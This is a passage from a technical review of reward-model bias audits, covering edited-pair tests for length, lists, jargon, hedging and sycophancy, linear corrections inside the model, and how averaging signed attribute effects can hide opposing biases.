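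Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) raise the broadest objection in *Compared to What?* They argue that any edit to a text also makes incidental changes in wording, so an effect means little until the researcher knows how the model responds to harmless rewording. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed a language model's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. When they rechecked an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect significantly larger than that of paraphrasing. The paraphrases have to alter about as many words as the edit does. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%.

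These experiments concern prompts to language models, and the objection applies less strongly to RATE's averages. A count of changed answers ignores the direction of each change, so random sensitivity always inflates it. RATE averages signed margins, so shifts from rewording tend to cancel if they raise the reward as often as they lower it. Yang and colleagues found a small but consistent effect with a signed measure. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds that a model would call its subject a professor rather than a nurse by about 0.5, although it changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

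The objection matters more for single pairs and for claims about how often an edit changes a verdict. A reward-model study can test this by adding a third rewrite that paraphrases the first, changing a similar share of its words but not the attribute. If the paraphrase typically scores about 0.3 points above or below the first rewrite, a margin of 0.2 in one warmth pair isn't evidence that the reward model responded to warmth.

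## What single-attribute tests have found in reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrite to test five attributes, with 100 queries for each: length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For length, structure and jargon, they took single-sentence English questions from the voting site Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology. GPT-4o wrote every version of every answer.

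Four reward models scored the pairs. They have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same Skywork preference data. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded) picked a winner in each pair. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the human verdict.

### Reading skew against human skew

The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Length was the larger bias despite its lower skew rate. People preferred the lists about as often as the reward models did, so the high rate for lists is not an error. But people preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs (30 of the 89 that had a majority), so the reward models' rate was 26 points too high.

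A skew rate therefore needs to be compared with the human skew, the share of pairs in which most people prefer the version with more of the attribute. Jargon is the clearest case. The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, so they went slightly against it overall, but most people preferred it in only 20.9%. The reward models thus overvalue jargon by 27 points, about as much as they overvalue length.

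A reward model and human raters can have equal skew rates but disagree on individual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also report the miscalibration rate, which is how often a model's choice differs from the human majority. This rate averaged 39.4% for the reward models. It was about 13% for structure, 41% for sycophancy and above 50% for both vagueness and jargon.

These figures are easier to interpret next to the rate that unrelated choices would produce. If a model's skew is m, the human skew is h, and the two sets of choices have nothing to do with each other, they disagree in this share of pairs:

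m(1 − h) + h(1 − m).

If reward models' choices were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on about 49% of jargon pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.209 × 0.525). The observed rate was slightly higher, so the reward models' choices didn't help predict which jargon versions people liked. For structure, both groups favored the structured version in about 89.5% of pairs, so unrelated choices would disagree in only 19%. The low observed rate of 13% is therefore mostly due to a shared preference for lists. For sycophancy, reward models favored the sycophantic version about as often as people did, roughly 50% of the time, but disagreed with people on two in five pairs.

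Some of that disagreement comes from the human votes. The study's agreement score gives a pair 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one split. Length scored 71.9%, meaning that 14 of 89 pairs had unanimous votes, fewer than the 22 or so expected if three people voted at random. The overall count against the longer versions, 59 to 30, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the verdict on any single length pair is weak evidence of what people like. Vagueness had the most consistent votes, with 56 of 98 pairs unanimous, but the three judges for that attribute were authors of the study.

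The LLM judges differed most from the reward models on sycophancy. They chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. (Matching people isn't necessarily the right target here. If people enjoy agreement that misleads them, a model with the same skew will reward it.)

### The same attribute in training data and in edited pairs

To find out where these preferences come from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

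People rejected jargon in almost four out of five edited pairs, although they appeared to mildly prefer it in existing text. One likely reason is that jargon in existing answers often comes with expertise, or with a technical question that calls for it, whereas the edit adds it to an answer for a general reader. The researchers also suggest that an attribute is more noticeable in isolation. A reward model that had faithfully learned the mild preference for jargon in its training data would look biased on the edited pairs.

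The study also correlates the difference in each attribute with the choice between the two edited versions. Averaged over the five attributes, the correlation is −0.12 for people, who lean slightly against them, and +0.36 for a reward model, which leans moderately towards them. This fits the idea that training exaggerates small regularities in the data, but doesn't establish it, because the study didn't train reward models from scratch on data with and without the imbalance and compare their skew.

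The edits have weaknesses too. Only the instruction for vagueness asks for versions of similar length. In the study's printed example of a vagueness pair, the vague answer has eight labelled points, while the specific answer is continuous prose. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, but they also chose lists in nine out of ten pairs, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

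### Length bias in both directions

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared attributes with correctness instead of human votes. The study tested three reward models from the newer Skywork V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model.

The length test uses grade-school maths problems. Each problem has a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. A language model, told not to change the result, expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is original or expanded.

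| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Verbose wins after linear correction | Reward–length correlation on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | +0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | +0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | +0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | +0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | +0.27 |

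DeBERTa could not distinguish concise correct answers from wrong ones, but it scored the correct answer higher 84% of the time when that answer was nearly three times as long. All four newer models were 8 to 25 percentage points less accurate with the verbose answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to overcorrection, because the developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

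The experiment shows that these models can rank a wrong answer above a long correct one, but length may not be the only cause. Only the verbose answer had been rewritten, so any awkward phrasing or error in the added working would also lower its score. A double rewrite would have reduced that problem.

The last column shows that longer responses on the benchmark RewardBench 2 tended to get higher rewards from all five models, including the four that penalised verbose maths answers in the experiment. A researcher who had only these correlations would have reported the wrong sign for the effect of expanding a maths answer in those four models. The correlations pool responses to different prompts, and good responses in a benchmark may simply be longer. On another dataset, with 64 responses to each prompt, Fein and colleagues found that the average size of the correlation was 0.32 when they pooled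 the prompts and only 0.10 within a prompt.

### A linear correction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each bias by changing the model's internal state. Let h be the list of numbers that a reward model's final layer turns into a score. They average h over verbose answers and over concise answers, subtract one average from the other, and rescale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which verbose answers differ from concise ones. The correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

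h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets the strength and is usually 1.

If the final layer is linear, with weights w, the reward changes by −α(p · h)(w · p). Suppose w · p is −0.2, and p · h is 3 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. The verbose answer then loses 0.6 points and the concise one loses 0.2, so removing both penalties raises the verbose answer's relative score by 0.4. This is another form of regression adjustment that uses an internal measure of verbosity instead of a word count, and it can also remove real quality.

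The correction worked fairly well for length. It brought most of the newer models' verbose accuracy close to their concise accuracy, though the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa fell to about chance, which suggests its earlier 84% came from length alone. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Huang and colleagues' length curve is fitted to responses pooled across prompts. In the dataset with 64 responses per prompt, it cut the average pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.12, slightly worse than before. The internal correction reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.04. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 64 maths answers, average accuracy was 62.1% with no correction, 62.8% with the internal correction and 61.2% with the curve. These differences are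 small, but they support correcting for length within a prompt when the aim is to choose among responses to it.

### Hedging, answer position and agreement

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. They argue that a reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last. By this ranking, a reward model should penalize hedging only when the answer is correct.

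The reward models mostly penalised hedging in both wrong and correct answers. When the answer was wrong, they preferred the plain version to the hedged one in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it chose the hedged version 63% of the time. Correct answers beat plain wrong answers less often when they were hedged, by 22.6 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice maths, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one in almost three quarters of cases.

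The linear correction reduced the average penalty for hedging to less than 2 points in every model, and in two models hedging slightly raised the score. When a corrected model could identify the right answer, it still tended to prefer the version without hedging. The full correction had mixed results in a related test, where answers ended with a label of low, medium or high confidence. It raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but removed useful information from Skywork-Llama-8B, where the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13.

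Position bias here concerns where an option appears in the question, not the order of two responses. When the question listed the options in a sentence, DeBERTa did better with the correct one last, while the newer models tended to do better with it first. In multiple-choice maths, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions A to D was 28 points, and the correction reduced it to 4. The newer models' accuracy varied less, and the correction made a significant difference in only some of them.

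To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues included a suggested answer in the user's message. They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion, so a change of answer couldn't be due to a lack of knowledge. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favoured it in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. The rate for the AllenAI model was 58%.

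They conclude that this bias resists linear correction because reducing harmful agreement also reduced helpful agreement. In Skywork-Qwen-8B on the BigBench tasks, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 37% to 16%, but the rate at which correct suggestions fixed the model's own mistakes also fell, from 57% to 17%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because when the reward model would otherwise choose the wrong answer, only the user's suggestion favours the right one, and any correction that removes the effect of agreement removes that benefit too. A result on multiple-choice maths is better evidence that the correction failed, because it raised the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89% and still lowered the rate of fixed mistakes from 96% to 28%.

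### Sensitivity to a language model's style

The fifth bias in Fein and colleagues' study is for or against responses that resemble a particular language model's writing. They measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model, relative to a panel of others, and correlated that with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some were larger. Responses that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's writing tended to get higher rewards from all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Responses that resembled Llama-2-7B's writing tended to get lower rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B (−0.21) and higher ones from DeBERTa (+0.16).

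Fein and colleagues interpret these correlations as contamination by style, but the data don't establish that. They come from existing responses to many prompts, and responses that resemble a better language model's may also be more accurate or complete. Testing the interpretation with edited pairs would require changing the style without changing the content, which is hard for something as diffuse as a model's way of writing.

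The claim that style resists linear correction is also less secure than the claim about sycophancy. One test measured how well a linear classifier could distinguish styles using the reward models' internal states. Removing one direction from those states left the classifier near chance in four of the five models, and the results for length were similar. The test does not show whether a linear correction would work on the rewards themselves.

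### Regressions on labelled attributes

Regression can cover many more attributes than edited pairs because it needs labels instead of new text. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features in Anthropic's preference dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, which contains 160,800 pairs. They then fitted

reward = prompt effect + β1 × feature 1 + β2 × feature 2 + … + error.

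The prompt effect accounts for differences between prompts. Each β estimates how much higher the reward is when a feature is present and the other labelled features are the same.

They fitted this to two OpenAssistant reward models, one trained on the Anthropic dataset and an earlier one that wasn't. From the earlier model to the later one, the coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09, and the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both models' scores span about 14 points, so a difference in scale can't explain the change of sign.

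Since the texts and labels were identical, the change must come from the reward models. This is good evidence that training on the dataset altered their response to harmlessness or to something correlated with it. The regression can't distinguish the two because it controls only for labeled features. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels depended on which language model assigned them.

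A small rewriting test partly checked the regression results. It used another language model to change the tone of about 1,600 response pairs while keeping their meaning, then counted new disagreements between the reward model and the human choice. Of the five features tested, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive. Eloquence had no significant effect, although it was one of the strongest features in the regression. The rewriting test was much smaller than the regression, so this doesn't prove that the eloquence coefficient was spurious, but the coefficient alone is not enough to predict the effect of an edit.

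The later reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. Among pairs that GPT-4 Turbo could tell apart, its labels matched the human choice 86% of the time when both reward models had agreed with that choice, but only 34% of the time when both had disagreed. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from questionable human choices, or from blind spots that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models share.

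### Attributes and memorised preferences

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used regression to predict how well a reward model classifies a pair, which is different from predicting its reward. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets. Every pair was in the training data for 20 of the resulting models and new to the other five. Memorisation is the difference between the average probability that the two groups assign to the human choice:

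memorisation = P(correct choice, pair seen) − P(correct choice, pair unseen).

In an invented example, a reward model gives the longer response a 70% chance of being preferred in any pair it hasn't seen. It therefore assigns 70% to the human choice when people chose the longer response and 30% when they chose the shorter one. If training on the pairs raises these to 85% and 75%, memorisation is 15 points in the first case and 45 in the second. Heavy memorisation of short chosen responses is thus a sign that the model's general rule favours long ones.

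Verhoeven and colleagues found this pattern after labelling 84 features per response. On unseen pairs, the reward models did better when the chosen response was longer or more complex and worse when it was shorter or simpler. They generalised easily to responses that complied with the request but had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal. Sycophancy labels added little overall, with one exception. The models did worse on unseen pairs when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, which suggests they undervalued this behaviour relative to the users who chose it.

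In the dataset with responses from 21 language models, which model wrote a response was the strongest predictor of memorisation. Yet the reward models ranked those 21 models much as users did, which is another reason not to treat every correlation between reward and style as a bias. A repeat with a reward model three times as large led to the same broad conclusions, so the study shows no sign reversal like the one for harmlessness in *SEAL*.

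Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal estimates. Their method is also less directly tied to the reward than the regression in *SEAL*, because a feature can make a human choice easier to predict without raising the score of the response that has it.

### What edited pairs and regressions can establish

An edited pair can support the causal claim that making a specific change to specific responses raised or lowered one model's reward. That claim is narrow, and it depends on how well the edit kept everything else the same. The regressions support claims about association in text that people and language models produce. They are useful for finding attributes to test and for predicting which existing responses will score well, but they can't establish how much reward a writer would gain by adding an attribute.

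The two methods can therefore find effects with opposite signs without either being wrong. In the newer models, longer responses tended to score higher across RewardBench 2, but expanding a correct maths answer made it less likely to beat a wrong one. The correlation matters to a developer filtering a large dataset, but the edited pairs are better evidence of whether training will encourage padding in maths answers, provided the developer has checked the rewrites.

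### Where the audits agree and conflict

The evidence is most consistent for older or smaller reward models, which tend to reward length more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found this with edited pairs, Fein and colleagues found it in DeBERTa, and Verhoeven and colleagues inferred it from errors on unseen pairs. The pattern is not general among newer models. Four of them penalised verbose maths answers, while four others favoured longer answers to general questions. The two groups had different training data, and the tasks and rewrites also differed. Running both tests on both groups would show which of these differences matters.

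The results on uncertainty also need careful labels, because vagueness and hedging are different attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models favoured vague answers, while Fein and colleagues' models penalised hedged ones. Both can make an answer less committal, but a vague answer can sound entirely confident. On sycophancy, one study measured a more agreeable tone and the other measured acceptance of a wrong answer, so a model with a near-human rate on the first measure could still have a serious fault on the second.

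The edited pairs cover a small part of what assistants write. Bharadwaj and colleagues used short English questions with no earlier conversation, and they note that sycophancy may behave differently over several turns. GPT-4o wrote all of their answers, so they measured the effect of jargon only as GPT-4o writes it. Fein and colleagues tested a single wording of the hedge, mostly on questions with a checkable answer, which leaves out advice, fiction and most other open-ended writing.

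The regressions include real multi-turn conversations, but they too are mainly in English. Verhoeven and colleagues found that accuracy on the few pairs with non-English responses dropped substantially when the reward model hadn't seen the pair in training. An effect measured in English may therefore differ in size, or even in sign, in another language.

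## How averaging attribute scores cancels opposing effects

An audit that tests attributes one at a time measures a separate effect for each, and researchers often average these effects into a single score. If the reward model rewards some attributes and penalises others, the opposite effects can cancel, leaving an average close to zero even though the model has strong preferences. Effects can also cancel when a single edit changes several attributes, or when researchers average results over prompts, raters or models.

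### Bundled edits, indexes and means over groups

Suppose that one warm phrase adds 0.40 points to the reward and one specific detail adds 0.20 (all the effects in this example are invented). A language model told to make an answer friendlier adds a warm phrase and drops two details to make room for it. The friendlier version's margin over the original is 1 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.20 = 0. In general, if attribute j is worth βj points per unit and the edit changes it by Δj units, then

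bundled margin = β1Δ1 + β2Δ2 + … + βkΔk.

The sum is zero whenever the gains and losses balance, even if every β is large. (An interaction, like the earlier one between warmth and correctness, would add another term.)

A bundled margin of zero correctly measures the edit's net effect on reward, but it doesn't show that warmth has no effect. A second edit that adds the same warm phrase but drops one detail instead of two would have a margin of +0.20, so a detail must be worth 0.20 and the warm phrase 0.40. Separating k attributes this way takes at least k edits that change them in different proportions. Making one edit per attribute that changes nothing else is usually simpler.

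An index starts from effects that the researcher has already separated:

index = w1β1 + w2β2 + … + wkβk, where the weights are positive and add up to 1.

The index is zero when the weighted positive and negative effects are equal in size. The researcher chooses the weights, whereas the amounts in a bundled margin depend on how the edit changed the text.

Averages can also hide a weakness when no score is negative. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, for any set of positive weights, one system can beat another on the weighted average while doing worse on a critical dimension. With four equal weights, a system that scores 1 on three dimensions and 0 on the critical one averages 0.75, which is higher than the average of a system that scores 0.70 on all four.

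*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) analyses reward models that score several attributes alongside overall preference. Its theory assumes that the covariances between the preference score and the attribute scores have a non-negative sum, because better responses tend to be better in several ways. Since this restricts only the sum, individual covariances can still be negative. For example, covariances of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6 satisfy the assumption, even though responses that score higher on the third attribute tend to score lower on preference.

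In the third kind of average, there is only one attribute, but its effect varies. If group g makes up a share πg of the sample and has a mean effect of μg, then

mean effect = π1μ1 + π2μ2 + … + πGμG.

Suppose a hedge raises the scores of answers about medicine by 0.30 points and lowers the scores of answers about arithmetic by the same amount. With equal numbers of each, the mean effect is zero. If the margins have a standard deviation of 1.0 within each topic, their standard deviation across both topics is √(1.0² + 0.3²) = 1.04, and few researchers would notice the extra 0.04. Splitting the prompts by topic reveals the effects. With 100 pairs per topic, the difference of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.14. Averaging over reward models can also hide opposing effects, since one model may reward an attribute that another penalises.

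Annotators' opposing preferences can cancel before the audit begins. Suppose half the annotators choose the hedged answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to margins of +1.39 and −1.39. The pooled rate is 50%, so a reward model fitted to all the choices learns a margin of zero. Testing that reward model can't recover the disagreement, which remains only in the annotators' separate choices.

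### Four clear effects with a mean of zero

In an invented audit of one reward model, a researcher makes 200 counterfactual pairs for each of four attributes, using different prompts for each attribute so that all 800 margins are independent. The margins for each attribute have a standard deviation of 1.0, so the standard error of each mean is 1/√200 = 0.071, and the 95% interval extends 0.14 points either side of the mean. In the table, z is the effect divided by its standard error.

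| Attribute added | Mean margin | 95% interval | z | z² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.40 | +0.26 to +0.54 | 5.66 | 32.0 |
| Specificity | +0.20 | +0.06 to +0.34 | 2.83 | 8.0 |
| Hedging | −0.35 | −0.49 to −0.21 | −4.95 | 24.5 |
| Correcting the user | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.11 | −3.54 | 12.5 |

All four intervals exclude zero. The mean of the effects is (0.40 + 0.20 − 0.35 − 0.25) / 4 = 0.00, with a standard error of 0.071/√4 = 0.035. Its 95% interval runs from −0.07 to +0.07, half as wide as the others because it uses all 800 pairs. A researcher who reported only this mean would appear to have precise evidence that these attributes hardly matter.

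The interval is correct for the mean, but it contains none of the four effects. *Misspecification of Cox regression models with composite endpoints* reports a similar result from simulated clinical trials with two outcomes. When the treatment affected the two outcomes differently, the interval around the pooled effect never contained the true effect on the first outcome.

The mean is also a poor guide to what training would encourage. If the effects are additive, a warm, specific, unhedged answer that doesn't correct the user would score 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1.20 points higher than a cool, vague, hedged one that does. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin corresponds to a 77% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

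A joint test compares all four effects with zero at once. When the estimates are independent, the test statistic is the sum of the squared z values, 32.0 + 8.0 + 24.5 + 12.5 = 77.0. Squaring removes the signs, so positive and negative effects can't offset each other. If all four true effects were zero, this sum would follow a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, so it would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time and would practically never reach 77.

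A heterogeneity test checks whether the effects differ from one another. It uses each effect's distance from their mean instead of from zero:

Q = Σ [(effect − mean) / standard error]².

The mean here is zero, so Q is also 77.0, but it has 3 degrees of freedom and a 5% cutoff of 7.8. The two tests would disagree if all four effects were +0.30, because the joint statistic would be 72 and Q would be zero.

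To show that the effects have opposite signs, the researcher needs at least one interval entirely above zero and another entirely below it. Neither test is enough, because two positive effects, such as +0.50 and +0.10, can also differ from each other and from zero.

### More data and a more precise null

Collecting more pairs doesn't stop the effects from canceling in the average. With 20,000 pairs per attribute and the same effects, the standard error of the mean falls to 0.0035 and its confidence interval narrows to ±0.007. This looks like even stronger evidence of no effect, even though the joint statistic rises to 7,700. If the true mean were +0.01 instead of zero, a large enough study would detect it, but the mean would still be tiny despite the model's four substantial preferences.

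Montgomery and Mahnken (2020), in *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints*, simulated this problem for medical studies that measure several outcomes. One of the tests they examined, O'Brien's ordinary least squares test, adds the outcomes' t statistics together, so it works much like an average of effects. When the treatment raised every outcome by half a standard deviation, the test detected an effect in at least 99.9% of simulated studies with 50 people per group.

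When the treatment raised half of the outcomes by that amount and lowered the other half equally, the detection rate was between 3% and 6% in 11 of 12 combinations of sample size and number of outcomes. A test at the 5% level would find about as many effects if there were none. (The remaining rate was 21%, for six outcomes and 50 people per group, which is out of line with the others.)

Partial cancellation can also mislead. In another simulation with 50 outcomes, the treatment lowered 25 by 0.01 to 0.25 standard deviations and raised the other 25 by 0.26 to 0.50, for a mean effect of +0.125. With 50 people per group, O'Brien's test detected an overall effect 99.4% of the time. A researcher who relied on it would report a general improvement from a treatment that made half of the outcomes worse. A reward model's mildly positive composite score can likewise hide large penalties on individual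 attributes.

### When the attributes share prompts

The audit used different prompts for each attribute. Researchers more often take 200 prompts, write one base answer to each, and edit that answer in four ways. Each attribute still has 200 pairs, so its own standard error stays at 0.071. But if the base answer to a prompt happens to score unusually low, all four margins for that prompt will be unusually high. The margins are then correlated, and the standard error of their mean becomes

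(σ/√n) × √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k],

where σ is the standard deviation of the margins, n is the number of prompts, k is the number of attributes, and ρ is the correlation between any two attributes' margins.

If the random parts of the five scores (the base answer and its four edits) are independent and equally variable, the correlation ρ is 0.5. The standard error of the mean is then 0.056 instead of 0.035, and its 95% interval widens to ±0.11, so the false null looks less precise. Negative correlations would narrow the interval, and could arise if specificity tends to lower the score on prompts where warmth raises it.

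The joint test can no longer add the squared z values, because the four estimates share some of their random error. The researcher has to estimate the covariances and include them, as *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* does for two outcomes measured on the same patients. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of attributes, the statistic in this example rises from 77 to 77 / (1 − 0.5) = 154. Comparing attributes on the same prompts makes their differences more precise. For example, the standard error of the gap between warmth and hedging falls from 0.10 to 0.071.

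A simple way to calculate the composite's standard error is to average the four margins for each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of those 200 averages by √200. This accounts for the correlations among the margins.

### Hedging or directness

The researcher could have called the third attribute directness and subtracted the hedged version's score from the direct one's. The 200 pairs and their rewards would be unchanged, but the effect would be +0.35 instead of −0.35. Likewise, "correcting the user", with an effect of −0.25, could become "letting the mistake stand", with an effect of +0.25.

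| Coding | Mean effect | Joint test (4 degrees of freedom) | Heterogeneity test (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Directness instead of hedging | +0.175 | 77.0 | 52.5 |
| Letting mistakes stand, too | +0.30 | 77.0 | 5.0 |

Renaming one attribute changes the mean from a precise null to five standard errors above zero. The heterogeneity test also depends on the coding. It is no longer significant in the last row, because 0.40, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25 are consistent with a common effect. Only the joint test is unaffected, because squaring the scores removes their signs. Four attributes allow 16 codings, across which the mean ranges from −0.30 to +0.30.

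A composite therefore needs a stated direction. For instance, the researcher could code every attribute so that a positive effect means the reward model gives higher scores to the version most people prefer. The composite would then measure how strongly the model's preferences match people's on average. The researcher has to fix the direction before scoring, because choosing each sign afterward to make its effect positive would guarantee a mean of zero or more.

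A coding error of this kind changed a published ranking. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had compared language models' answers to a Lithuanian workplace survey with those of real employees. Thirteen of the 68 items had reversed wording, such as "I usually resist new ideas". The researchers had reversed the human answers to these items, so that a high number always meant a positive attitude, but not the models' answers. On the item about new ideas, people averaged 4.14 after reversal and gpt-5.4-mini averaged 1.97 without it, an apparent gap of more than two points. The human average before reversal was 1.86, so the two had nearly agreed. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) corrected the coding and rescored the models. All 36 scores rose, but by different amounts, and gpt-5.4-mini fell from first place to tenth.

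They also corrected an error in how the original study handled the direction of edits. The study had changed managers into non-managers in some respondents' profiles and non-managers into managers in others. It then averaged the effects without regard to direction, so they offset each other and the effect of the person's role looked small.

The same mistake is easy to make with a reward model. If warmth adds 0.40 points to the reward, rewriting a cool answer to be warm raises the reward by 0.40, and rewriting a warm answer to be cool lowers it by 0.40. With equal numbers of each, the average of "rewrite minus original" is zero. RATE avoids this by always subtracting the cool version's reward from the warm version's.

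The mean also depends on the unit chosen for each attribute. If the researcher had added two warm phrases instead of one and the effect had doubled to 0.80, the mean of the four effects would be +0.10 instead of zero. A similar problem affects rewards built from a checklist of criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the criteria can contribute unequally to the total, and tests a rescaling that equalizes their contributions by giving each criterion the same gain. Researchers still have to decide whether the contributions should be equal.

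### Reporting the effects separately

The most direct remedy is to report each attribute's effect with its own interval, as Reber and colleagues do for three public reward models. This keeps the sign and size of every effect, and readers who want a composite can calculate one with their own weights.

Reporting each attribute separately produces more estimates, which makes a false positive more likely. If none of the four attributes had an effect, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%, and with 20 attributes it would be 64%. For the same reason, we can't be 95% confident that four separate 95% intervals are all right.

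Herkner, Posch and colleagues (2026) describe several corrections in *Comparison of primary analysis strategies of randomized controlled trials with multiple endpoints*. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Specificity has the weakest result in the audit, with a p-value of 0.0047. Multiplying by four, for the four tests, gives 0.019, which is still significant. In an audit of 20 attributes, the corrected value would be 0.094, which is not significant. Holm's method is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, which would leave specificity at 0.0047.

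These corrections reduce false positives among separate effects but don't make a composite more informative. They may even make a composite more attractive, because it needs only one test and no correction. Herkner and colleagues simulated medical trials and found that composites and other global methods usually detected effects more often than separate corrected tests. But the global methods could also give significant results when the effects differed between outcomes. The researchers therefore recommend examining each component as well, and note that a composite is meaningful only if the treatment moves all its components in the same direction.

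Researchers who can predict the direction of each effect in advance can instead use Montgomery and Mahnken's test. It counts correct predictions, giving less weight to outcomes that are highly correlated with others, and checks whether the predictions do better than guessing. Opposite signs don't weaken this test. In simulations with 50 outcomes, 10 people per group and predictions that were 90% accurate, it succeeded 99% of the time whether or not the effects had the same sign. However, it needs more than four attributes. A researcher who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance (6.25%) of getting all four right, so even a perfect record wouldn't be significant at the 5% level.

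A composite score of zero can result from poor measurement as well as from cancellation or a true absence of effects. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examines whether people who say they value an attribute also reward it more in AI responses. When the researchers measured the attributes with simple text features, the mean coefficient was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.09. With broader profiles of the same attributes, it was 0.85, and the difference remained significant after Holm's correction. The researchers consider weak measurement a plausible explanation for the small average.

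### Signed and absolute averages

A researcher can average the absolute values of the effects to get a single score in which opposing effects don't cancel. In the audit, the mean absolute effect is (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.30.

A study can report both signed and absolute averages, as *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) does for grading errors. The mean signed error measures whether a language model is harsh or lenient overall, and the mean absolute error measures how far off its marks are on average. If the model marks one essay a point too high and another a point too low, its mean signed error is 0 and its mean absolute error is 1.

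In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues average the absolute changes that their surface edits make to the chosen response's margin over the rejected one, then add a penalty for each edit that reverses the preference. They give pairs with high totals less weight in training. The absolute value suits this purpose because a change in either direction suggests that the reward model relies on surface features. But the total doesn't show which features the model rewards and which it penalises.

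Noise inflates an average of absolute effects. When the true effect is zero, the estimate will almost never be exactly zero, and taking the absolute value makes every error positive. With a standard error of 0.071, a reward model with no preferences would have an expected mean absolute effect of 0.80 × 0.071 = 0.06. With only 20 pairs per attribute, it would be 0.18. A small study of a model with no preferences could therefore report a larger average than a large study of a slightly biased model.

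One way to reduce this error is to square the effects and subtract the part expected from noise. The average squared effect in the audit is 0.09625. Subtracting the squared standard error, 0.005, leaves 0.09125, whose square root is about 0.30. For a model with no preferences, the corrected square averages zero over repeated studies, though it can be slightly negative in a single study. *A New Effect Size for Meta‐Analysis of Magnitude* describes the same upward distortion in ecology and evolution research. It proposes a different measure, lnM, a log ratio based on the variation between and within groups.

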